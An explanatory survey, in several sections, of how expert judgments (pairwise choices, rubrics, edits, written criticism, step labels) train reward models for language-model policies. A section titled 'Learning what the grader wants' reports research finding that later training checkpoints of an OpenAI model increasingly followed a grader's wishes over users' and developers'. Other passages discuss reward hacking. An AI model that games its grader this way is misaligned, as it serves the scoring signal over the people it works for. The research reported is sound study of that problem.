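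The reward model scored well below 78% on text written by AI. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 lay crowdworkers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers agreed with its ranking only 56.4% of the time. This figure is more relevant to training, because a policy in training also writes AI text, although part of the drop may come from differences in taste between the crowdworkers and Reddit users.

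*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from specialized data, though its labels reflected human choices less directly. In its test, a model picks the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs. Some pairs came from readership figures. For others, the researchers assumed that an original human story was better than a version that a model had deliberately made worse.

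WQRM, an existing model that draws on professional writers' edits of AI text, scored 24.0% on this test, no better than guessing. Language models made most of the test's initial rankings and people then checked them, so the low score doesn't mean the professionals' judgments were useless. Professional writers and general readers prefer different prose, so a reward model trained on one group's taste can fail a test based on another's.

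### Open preference data from specialists

Researchers can rarely study how the choice of annotators affects a trained model, because companies keep their preference data private. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

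*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons of answers to general, science and engineering, programming, and multilingual tasks. NVIDIA looked for annotators with relevant education or work experience for the science and programming tasks, and for fluent speakers for the multilingual ones. The dataset includes judgments from up to three people for each pair, with the strength of each preference and a short written reason. Developers can therefore test whether the strengths or reasons improve a reward model, which most preference datasets don't allow.

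Reward models trained on this data scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two tests of reward models. This is good evidence for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using specialists, because NVIDIA didn't have lay annotators label the same pairs. The dataset also has no separate category for law or medicine, where an undetected error might matter most.

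### Learning what the grader wants

The reward hacking discussed so far exploits particular flaws, such as a bias toward length or a badly worded criterion. A policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published evidence of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

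Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

This was one run of one model, and it didn't compare preference rewards with rubric rewards. But the problem could arise with either, because both rely on a grader. A policy might learn what a reward model trained on lawyers' choices scores highly, or how an LLM judge applies each criterion in their rubric, instead of what the lawyers value. Better expert data would bring the grader's scores closer to the lawyers' judgments, but training would still reward the policy for exploiting any remaining differences. Developers should therefore test a trained model with experts whose judgments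 weren't used to train it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies trains matched models, one on experts' choices and the other on the same experts' rubrics. Gunjal et al. used physicians' rubrics but no physicians' choices. Zhang et al. compared both kinds of reward, but GPT-4.1 supplied the judgments. Jia et al. and Liao et al. trained on human choices but don't identify the people who chose as writing experts.

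A fair experiment could start with a few dozen practicing lawyers and a large set of legal prompts. Each lawyer would compare answers for half of her prompts and write rubrics for the other half. Another lawyer would do the reverse, so that both methods cover every prompt. Both methods should get equal hours of the lawyers' time, because equal numbers of judgments would favor the method that takes longer per judgment.

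The developers would then train two copies of one starting model. A reward model trained on the choices would score one copy's answers, and an LLM judge would score the other's using the rubrics. The reward model and the judge should start from the same language model, so that neither method has a more capable scorer. Both methods should use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and length limits, and each should be run several times.

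Both rewards would become outdated as the policy improves, so every few weeks the lawyers would compare new answers for the first copy and spend the same time revising rubrics for the second, looking especially at strong answers that tie. A third copy could learn from quick overall ratings, to separate the effect of comparing documents from the effect of judging each one as a whole. A fourth could learn from both comparisons and rubrics, since Tencent's results suggest that combining them may work better than using either alone.

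Other lawyers would compare the finished models' work without knowing which model produced which document, and with enough time to read it properly. They would also say whether they could send each document to a client, and specialists would check for errors that a reader might miss. If one model's work is better 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it is better only 55% of the time, the test would need about 780. At an hour per comparison, the larger test would take 780 hours of lawyers' time, not counting the error checks.

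The lawyers should test the models at several stages of training, because one reward might do better at first and then fail under heavier optimization. If the model trained on choices stayed ahead after the rubric writers had run out of useful criteria to add, and it still did better when the answers compared were equally long, that would be strong evidence that choices contain information lawyers can't write down. If the rubric-trained model caught up after two or three revisions of the rubrics, then the first rubrics were incomplete, but the lawyers could have written down most of what mattered.

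## Methods that derive rubrics from pairwise choices

A developer can derive a rubric from lawyers' choices. The lawyers compare pairs of documents, and a language model then writes criteria that would explain their choices. The developer can use those criteria to grade answers that no lawyer has read. Several groups published methods of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

The main difficulty, as Xie and colleagues point out, is that nobody can deduce from the winning answer which criteria it met. If two memos differ in six ways, any one of those differences, or several together, could explain a lawyer's preference. The developer has to use the model to generate a possible reason, then test that reason on other choices.

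### A criterion that explains one choice and fails on the next

Suppose a company asks its law firm whether it can enforce a non-compete clause against a former employee. The policy writes two memos, and both conclude that a court would probably enforce the clause. Only memo A explains the employee's best argument, that the clause covers too wide an area. A lawyer picks memo A. A language model then reads both memos and her choice, and writes the criterion "The memo presents the strongest argument against its own conclusion." The criterion sounds sensible, an LLM judge can check it, and it favors memo A.

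The next client asks for the last day it can appeal a judgment. The statute clearly allows 30 days. Memo C states the date in two sentences. Memo D states the same date, then adds a page on a theory that every court has rejected but that would give the client more time. The lawyer picks C because a client who reads D might think it can wait, but the criterion favors D.

The model could revise the criterion to "presents an opposing argument if a court might accept it", which agrees with both choices. But this version is harder to check than the first, because the LLM judge has to know which arguments a court might accept, and that knowledge is much of what clients pay lawyers for.

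### Finding missing criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with human-written rubrics and add to them while the policy trains. At each training step, they do the following for every prompt in the batch:

1. The current policy writes answers, and so does an earlier version of it (either the original model or the policy from the previous step).
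2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads eight pairs, each with one answer from each version, along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. A model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini checks the current policy's answers against the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy using those rewards.

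One example from Rezaei and colleagues is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks under this rubric, and the difference only emerges when the answers are compared. Rezaei and colleagues count the claim about specificity as a strength. It is wrong, since sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a chemist would have caught the error before a policy was trained on it.

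They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. Let g be the update that the policy would get from the true reward and ĝ the update it gets from the rubric. Then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each correct addition to the rubric lowers the second factor, which lowers the largest possible error. The argument assumes that quality consists of criteria someone could list, and people who believe in tacit criteria reject that assumption.

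Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from separate runs on science prompts with rubrics by experts.

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
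| Plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The reported gain of about 8 points over fixed rubrics is on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. It shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for answer length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198. The same model extracted the criteria in the last two rows, but it found more useful ones when it could see two answers side by side.

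No person chooses between answers in this method. A lawyer couldn't judge eight pairs per prompt at every step, but she could take over part of o3-mini's role by picking the better answer in a sample of pairs. Her choices would at least settle which differences count in an answer's favor.

### Learning to write rubrics from recorded choices

Other methods start with a dataset of choices and train a model to write rubrics for new prompts. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and ask it to write a rubric of "hard rules", which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and "principles", which are more general qualities that separate the two answers. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and they discard any rubric that leads it to pick the rejected answer. Finally, they train one small model to write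 rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge pairs with them.

Across ten tests of judgment, the trained pair of models picked the right answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the same base model when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without this training.

The filtering step has two weaknesses. It would pass the first criterion from the non-compete memo, because that criterion favors memo A. It would also tend to remove pairs where a lawyer chose a memo for reasons that nobody can put into words, since no rubric would reproduce her choice. The remaining dataset would make her preferences look easier to write down than they are. A developer working with experts should set aside the pairs that no rubric reproduces and ask the experts about them.

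Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start from models trained in this way and improve both with reinforcement learning. In their system, Rubric-ARM, a rubric generator reads the prompt x and writes a rubric r. A judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and names a winner o. If o* is the recorded choice, the objective is to

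maximize the average of 1[o = o*], where r ~ generator(x) and o ~ judge(x, y₁, y₂, r)

The bracket equals 1 when the judge agrees with the recorded choice and 0 otherwise. A rubric counts as good if it helps the judge pick the answer the rater picked, so nobody has to specify a correct rubric.

Xu and colleagues alternate between training the judge with the generator fixed and training the generator with the judge fixed, because if both trained at once, each would be learning from a model that was still changing. They train the judge first, since an unreliable judge would reward good and bad rubrics almost at random. This raised the average on the ten tests from 70.1% to 74.8%. Starting with the generator gave 72.4%, but about 1.75 points of the 2.4-point difference come from a single test of precise instruction-following.

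Policies trained with Rubric-ARM also improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 42.5% after DPO on pairs that Rubric-ARM had labeled. Rubric-ARM was less accurate at judging literary taste. It chose the preferred text in 63.2% of the creative-writing pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, though the standard reward models did worse.

### Criteria written for a single pair

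Rubric-ARM's generator isn't given the answers, so its rubric can't simply describe the winner. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that risk and use both answers to get sharper criteria. A large model first profiles each answer separately on the qualities relevant to the prompt, and must quote the words that support each point. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two profiles. A smaller model, also given both answers, learns to write similar rubrics.

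With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three tests was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the profiles. Training the rubric writer on 1,000 pairs gave 85.6%, and training it on 12,000 pairs raised this only to 86.0%. Experts could realistically judge 1,000 pairs, but the rubric writer here learned by imitating rubrics from a larger model, with 235 billion parameters.

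In one case from the paper, a rejected company summary breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric requires that the summary not be cut off. Being cut off is a good reason to reject this summary, but nobody would think to include that requirement in a standard for company summaries.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge gains from criteria written for the specific pair it is comparing. Their judge scored 90.7% on a general test with such criteria and 86.2% with criteria written from the prompt alone. On a set of Chinese users' preferences, the figures were 82.3% and 75.5%. However, the system has to write new criteria for every comparison, so an expert can't approve a rubric in advance. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with image generation, a model explains why one image won, but must phrase each criterion so that a judge can check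 it without seeing the other image.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that a rubric can make a reward model less accurate, though the methods above assume that rubrics help. They trained two reward models that reason in words before choosing, then gave each one rubrics written by its base model. Average accuracy on four tests fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the model based on Tulu 3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the stronger one, based on Qwen3.

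Individual rubrics can raise or lower accuracy much more than the averages show. On 300 difficult pairs, the Qwen3 reward model was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated poorly. Some of this difference results from how the rubrics were rated, because GPT-5 was told which answer had been chosen and rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the two answers. But the reward model evidently follows bad criteria as well as good ones.

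Kawabata and Sugawara use recorded choices to tell the two apart. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and they calculate the judge's margin with and without each one:

m = log P(chosen answer) − log P(rejected answer)

Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives the chosen answer a 60% probability, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this probability to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still ranks the chosen answer first.

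The rubric writer then trains with DPO, using the most helpful rubric as the chosen text and the most misleading as the rejected one. The judge learns to classify a rubric as helpful or unhelpful before using it, and at test time it judges without any rubric it finds unhelpful. This raised the averages to 58.3% and 78.5%. When the researchers switched from 90% good rubrics to 90% bad ones, the ordinary Qwen3 reward model's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the new model's fell only from 76% to 70%.

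### A shared bank of criteria

In the memo example, the second choice exposed the mistake in the criterion. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, build this kind of correction into the method. They keep one bank of criteria for all prompts and learn which ones matter for which prompt. For answers A and B, the score is

F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(A, B)

Here zᵢ shows which answer does better on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's overall importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to prompt x. For example, the learned relevance of a criterion about opposing arguments could be high for questions about enforcing a contract but low for questions about deadlines. Training minimizes log(1 + exp(−F)) with the chosen answer as A. This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with F in place of the difference in rewards. After each round, a model examines the pairs that the bank still misranks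 or ranks correctly by only a small margin, writes wrong answers that look good for them, and proposes new criteria.

Sun and colleagues tested the bank on RubricBench, whose makers selected pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. The judge was the same model in every row:

| Source of the criteria | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| The judge itself | 59.0% | 48.8% |
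| Rubric-ARM's generator | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Bank learned from choices | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| People | 83.1% | 92.5% |

Rubric-ARM did worse here than no rubric, despite its good results on other tests. Its generator may have learned criteria, such as thoroughness, that correlate with winning in ordinary pairs but fail when an answer only looks thorough. The learned bank nearly matched people overall but not on safety. Sun and colleagues attribute that gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as whether an answer includes a necessary warning. Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy, so training only weakly favors criteria that cover them, and experts should write those criteria themselves.

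### Whose preferences these methods recovered

| Method | Source of the choices |
|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | o3-mini |
| OpenRubrics | Public datasets, with many labels from models or programs |
| Rubric-ARM | The general part of OpenRubrics |
| CDRRM | 3,000 pairs from OpenRubrics |
| C2 | 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback |
| Support Vector Rubrics | NVIDIA's human annotators, some with relevant specialist backgrounds |

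Even for medical questions, *OpenRubrics* used preferences from two reward models, which ranked answers written by several language models. Training a policy with the resulting rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for the best alternative reward. But a reward model's preferences may be easier for another model to describe than a physician's, since both models learned from similar text.

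Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with experts, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports on more than 5,000 questions in fields such as law, business and health. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers removed weak reports beforehand, so the annotators had to choose between two good ones.

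A rubric generator then wrote criteria from the question alone, and an LLM judge scored each report on them separately. The generator received a reward of +1 if the preferred report scored higher and −1 if it didn't. It was also rewarded for how sensible a language model rated the rubric, so its criteria reflect that model's judgments as well as the annotators'. Lv and colleagues found that these rubrics matched held-out human choices better than generic or prompted rubrics, and that training on them improved report-writing systems. However, the annotators rotated across questions, and a master's degree in one subject doesn't make someone an expert in the others. Their choices may reflect what educated readers like in a report more than what a specialist would check.

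### What written criteria keep and what they lose

The *Open Rubric System* paper warns that criteria derived from preferences can absorb the raters' biases. The lawyers in JudgmentBench favored longer memos, and a model asked to explain their choices might write the criterion "covers the issues thoroughly", which would make a possible bias part of the rubric. But a lawyer can read that criterion, object to it and delete it, which she can't do with the parameters of a reward model. In Jia and Yang's system, experts review proposed changes to their field's guidelines before the changes take effect.

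Criteria may also stay useful longer than the choices they came from, which become less useful for training as the model changes. The rule about arguments a court might accept would still apply to next year's model, and a developer can reuse it on thousands of prompts without asking the lawyer again.

The rubric omits anything that influenced the lawyer's choice but was never written down. Asking her may not recover it, since experts' stated criteria did not help a model predict their scores in Lin and colleagues' study. A developer can estimate the loss by training a reward model on a set of lawyers' choices, deriving a rubric from the same set, and comparing how well each predicts held-out choices. If the reward model is right 70% of the time and the rubric 64%, the choices contain information that the rubric lacks.

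Lawyers should then read the pairs that only the reward model got right. In some, the reward model may just have picked the longer memo. In others, a lawyer may be able to name the missing criterion. Any remaining pairs, where lawyers agree on the better memo but can't say why, would be the best evidence for tacit criteria.

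## Other data experts can supply: demonstrations, edits, written criticism and records of their work

A lawyer who can't explain why one memo is better than another may still be able to write a better one herself or correct the weaker one line by line. Either would give the developer information that her choice between the two memos leaves out. Experts can also criticize an answer in writing, mark the step where its reasoning fails, or build a task that a program can grade. Records of their ordinary work already contain some of their judgments.

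### Demonstrations: answers the model wouldn't write

Pairwise choice is of little use when every answer is bad. Suppose nearly all the policy's letters either threaten the supplier or give in to it. A good commercial lawyer might propose partial deliveries during the 30 days and reserve the client's rights in one sentence. If the policy writes a letter like that once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers will include one only about 15% of the time. If it writes one in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.16%, and the lawyer will almost never be able to choose it.

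She can write the letter herself. Researchers call such an answer a demonstration, and training on it supervised fine-tuning. The loss is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of her letter. Training makes each token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token that the policy already gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so training pushes hardest where the lawyer wrote something the policy wouldn't have. The method needs no reward model and no sampled answers, so the policy doesn't have to produce a good letter by chance first.

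The results of imitation vary a lot. Fine-tuning on novelists' books changed models' prose enough that professional writers came to favor it. But in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, imitating expert answers produced the lowest HealthBench score of any training method. Imitation weights the lawyer's greeting as heavily as her reservation of rights, and it gives the model no examples of bad letters to avoid.

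Some researchers try to get more out of demonstrations. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses them to teach models to reason in fields without automatic checks, partly to reduce the need for costly human preferences. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains the policy on that reward. These are its results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

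| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | Medical questions (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Reward inferred from the demonstrations | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

In mathematics, the inferred reward closed most of the gap between imitation and the automatic check. It helped little on the other two tests, and with Llama 3.1 8B, plain imitation did better on both. A developer would want this method mainly for subjects such as medicine, where the evidence for it is weakest.

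Demonstrations can also come from a model stronger than the one being trained, instead of from a human expert. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models build 112,686 professional tasks across 612 occupations and a teacher model carry them out, using about 63 tool calls per task. They then trained smaller models to imitate the teacher, and one of these rose from 879 to 1565 Elo on GDPval-AA, a test based on GDPval's professional tasks.

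On the same tasks, demonstrations from a stronger teacher added another 235 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. Zeng and colleagues also found that students picked up their teacher's working habits, so a developer who pays people for demonstrations should consider how they work as well as how good the result is. The study included no human demonstrators, so it can't show whether a professional would have taught the models more.

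The main weakness of human demonstrations is that the expert has to do the whole job. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours each on average, and a demonstration gives only one example of a good answer, without showing which other answers would have been acceptable. Demonstrations therefore make most sense for tasks at which the model nearly always fails. Once the model sometimes succeeds, choosing between its answers or working on automatic checks can be a better use of the expert's time.

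### Edits: a comparison with everything else held fixed

An expert usually takes less time to correct a draft than to write one. Her edits also show which differences mattered to her, because the two versions differ only where she thought a change was needed.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can use a single edit. The corrected text is a demonstration, the original and corrected texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

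The best way to use an expert's edits depends on how thorough they are. Training the model to imitate the corrected letter works well if she fixed everything. If she stopped once the letter was good enough to send, the preference pair is safer, because it assumes only that she improved the letter. The size of an edit is harder to interpret, because changing "may" to "must" in a contract alters one word but can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

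To connect edits to the usual mathematics of preferences, Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes answer y into y′, and π* is the best policy. If the best policy would write y′ four times as often as y, users are four times as likely to change y into y′ as y′ into y. Edits then follow the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption is convenient but hard to check, because nobody sees the same lawyer edit the letter in both directions.

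The researchers trained one policy for each use of the edits, then had an algorithm choose among the policies based on how much editing each one's answers needed. This generally worked better than relying on one kind of feedback. However, the users were simulated, and real professionals may edit less consistently.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used edits by professional writers to train reward models. Their dataset has 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and nonfiction written by language models, each paired with an expert's improved version, which typically has about eight changes. Both versions have quality scores from 1 to 10. The researchers trained on 1,000 of these pairs, and the best model was a small one that learned from both the pairs and the scores. This is the WQRM that did no better than guessing in the StoryAlign test.

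It did much better on a benchmark that Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled from five sets of writing judgments. The table compares it with OpenAI's o3 and Pangram, the commercial AI detector. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs in the test | Trained on edits | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI text (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Long texts, some human and some AI (Art or Artifice) | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
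| AI drafts and expert edits (LAMP) | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Two human writers (Style Mimic) | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Two AI texts, judged by a crowd (LM Arena) | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The 74% average overstates how well the model judges writing, because an AI detector gets a perfect score on the first set without judging quality. Without that set, the average is 68%. The model still learned more than how to detect AI text, since it beat the detector Pangram by 16 points on the edited drafts and by 20 points on pairs of human texts. Its failure on crowd judgments matters less, because general readers and professional writers often like different prose.

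The researchers then tested whether the reward model could pick better text. For each of 100 drafts, a model that had learned from the edits wrote 20 revisions, and the reward model picked one. Nine professional writers ranked that revision against the original draft and a randomly chosen revision. The reward model's pick had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

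These are good results for about a thousand edits, but picking from 20 revisions is a weak test of the reward. The researchers didn't train a policy against it, so we don't know how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it. They also acknowledge that editing a draft removes clichés and clumsy sentences but doesn't make it as good as a professional's own work. If the supplier letter takes the wrong approach, the lawyer should write a new one instead of editing it.

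### Written criticism: the reason for the verdict

An edit shows that the lawyer deleted a sentence but not why. In written criticism, she can explain that the sentence would antagonize a supplier the client still needs. She can also mention faults she doesn't know how to fix.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series includes written criticism as well as preference pairs. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators, who wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer, beginning with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Other annotators then revised some of the answers to address the criticism.

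The researchers trained one model to write criticism and another to revise answers. To answer a question, the system uses both models: it writes several drafts, criticizes them, and revises them. With enough drafts and revisions to choose from, a system of 70-billion-parameter models scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek R1.

Some human editors ignored the criticism and changed whatever they liked. Their edits tended to make answers shorter, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. The trained editing model often returned the draft unchanged, because most words in a human revision are the same as in the draft, so copying gives a small imitation loss. Wang and colleagues fixed this with preference pairs in which a good revision was ranked above an unchanged copy or a revision that ignored the criticism. They also kept only the three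 critics who agreed most about each answer, which removes careless verdicts but in medicine could also remove the one physician who noticed a dangerous dose.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used criticism to train the policy itself. They consider tasks in which an expert can judge answers well but can't read the hundred thousand or so that reinforcement learning requires. A smaller model, the proxy, has to stand in for the expert most of the time. Their most effective method works as follows:

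1. The expert criticizes and scores a few thousand answers from the starting policy, and the proxy learns to write the same kind of criticism and score.
2. The policy trains for a few hundred steps, with the proxy's scores as its reward.
3. The improved policy writes new answers, and the expert criticizes and scores them.
4. The proxy trains on the new criticism, and the policy resumes training with the updated proxy.

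The third step is the usual remedy for reward hacking, except that the expert writes criticism instead of comparing answers. A version that needs fewer resources skips training the proxy. A strong model turns about ten pieces of criticism into a rubric for the proxy's prompt, and the expert checks 100 answers every 50 training steps to see whether the policy has started exploiting the rubric.

Ye and Benton had the model Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. They measured the share of the possible gain that each method achieved:

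gain recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score when the expert grades everything − starting score)

Grading everything raised the story scores by 39 points out of 100, so a method that recovers 35% of that gain raises them by about 14 points.

| Method | Stories | Fewer expert judgments needed | Research plans | Fewer expert judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without criticism | 8% | – | 39% | – |
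| Criticism turned into a rubric | Up to 35% | 50 times | About 35% | 30 times |
| Proxy trained on less criticism | About 80% | Up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Proxy trained on more criticism | 100% | 3 times | 100% | – |

The rubrics helped with the stories, mostly in the first round, but for research plans they did no better than the proxy's ordinary grading prompt. Training the proxy on the criticism worked much better for both. When a proxy learned from the scores alone, even with as much data as the most expensive version, the policy went wrong within 200 steps every time. Another proxy learned from the criticism without any scores and did as well as one that had both, so an expert might not need to grade answers at all.

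However, the "expert" in these experiments was a larger Claude model. It wrote long, orderly criticism of every story, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Novelists would write less, change their minds more and disagree with one another. A language model may also find it easier to imitate another model's criticism than a person's. The researchers compared criticism with scores, so the study doesn't show how well pairwise choices would have worked. The smallest story experiment began with 3,000 pieces of criticism. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 750 hours to write them, before the second round began.

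### Step-level labels: where the reasoning goes wrong

Step-level labels record whether each part of the reasoning is sound. They can identify the error when a memo reaches the right conclusion from a statute that doesn't apply. A reader who compares that memo with another may miss the error, and a program that checks only the conclusion will miss it.

The best-known example is in mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of solutions by an OpenAI model as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They released 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To save labelers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way reduced the number of labels needed for the same result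 by a factor of about 2.6.

A process reward model learns from such labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.08 if one step drops to 0.1. Multiplying also penalizes length, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55, so a careful argument could score lower because it has more steps.

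They used the scores to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of problems, a higher share than with a reward model trained only on final answers. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both methods, with the large reward model supplying the labels in place of people. The study didn't use the rewards for reinforcement learning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that later attempts to do so have found only limited gains over rewarding the final answer.

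Human labels of this kind take a lot of time. For Pandit and colleagues' test of difficult proofs, mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, including several rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step. Experts also disagree about where an error begins. In a small pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), annotators of physics solutions agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

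Researchers therefore looked for ways to label steps automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an influential method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. The step's label depends on how often these attempts reach the known answer. The labels are cheap, but they measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, and a false step can lead there too.

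*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, despite having the least data. But it was the worst at picking one of eight solutions, and a model trained on automatic labels was the best, probably because this test counts only the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that human or other direct step labels remain important for locating errors, and that a model trained on inferred labels did this very poorly. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), human labels now serve largely as seed data and as tests of automatic methods.

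Experts can also check faults that a model has already found, which is easier than finding them from scratch. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had mathematicians score whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score. A verifier could get the score right while inventing the faults, so the mathematicians also scored its criticism, and a second model learned to do the same. Apart from a check on formatting, the verifier's reward was

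reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × quality of the criticism

If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier might also predict 0.5, but because of a gap that isn't in the proof. The first factor would then be 1 and the second 0, so the verifier's reward would be 0. Adding the second factor raised the average quality of the criticism from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate.

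The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels with automatic ones. The verifier examined each proof many times, and other runs checked the faults it reported. Because of the mathematicians' earlier work, training no longer needed new labels from them, at least for competition problems.

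People who label proofs now also get help from models. The interface for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows annotators several model-written analyses, with instructions not to trust them by default. The analyses save time but could lead annotators to overlook a fault that every model missed.

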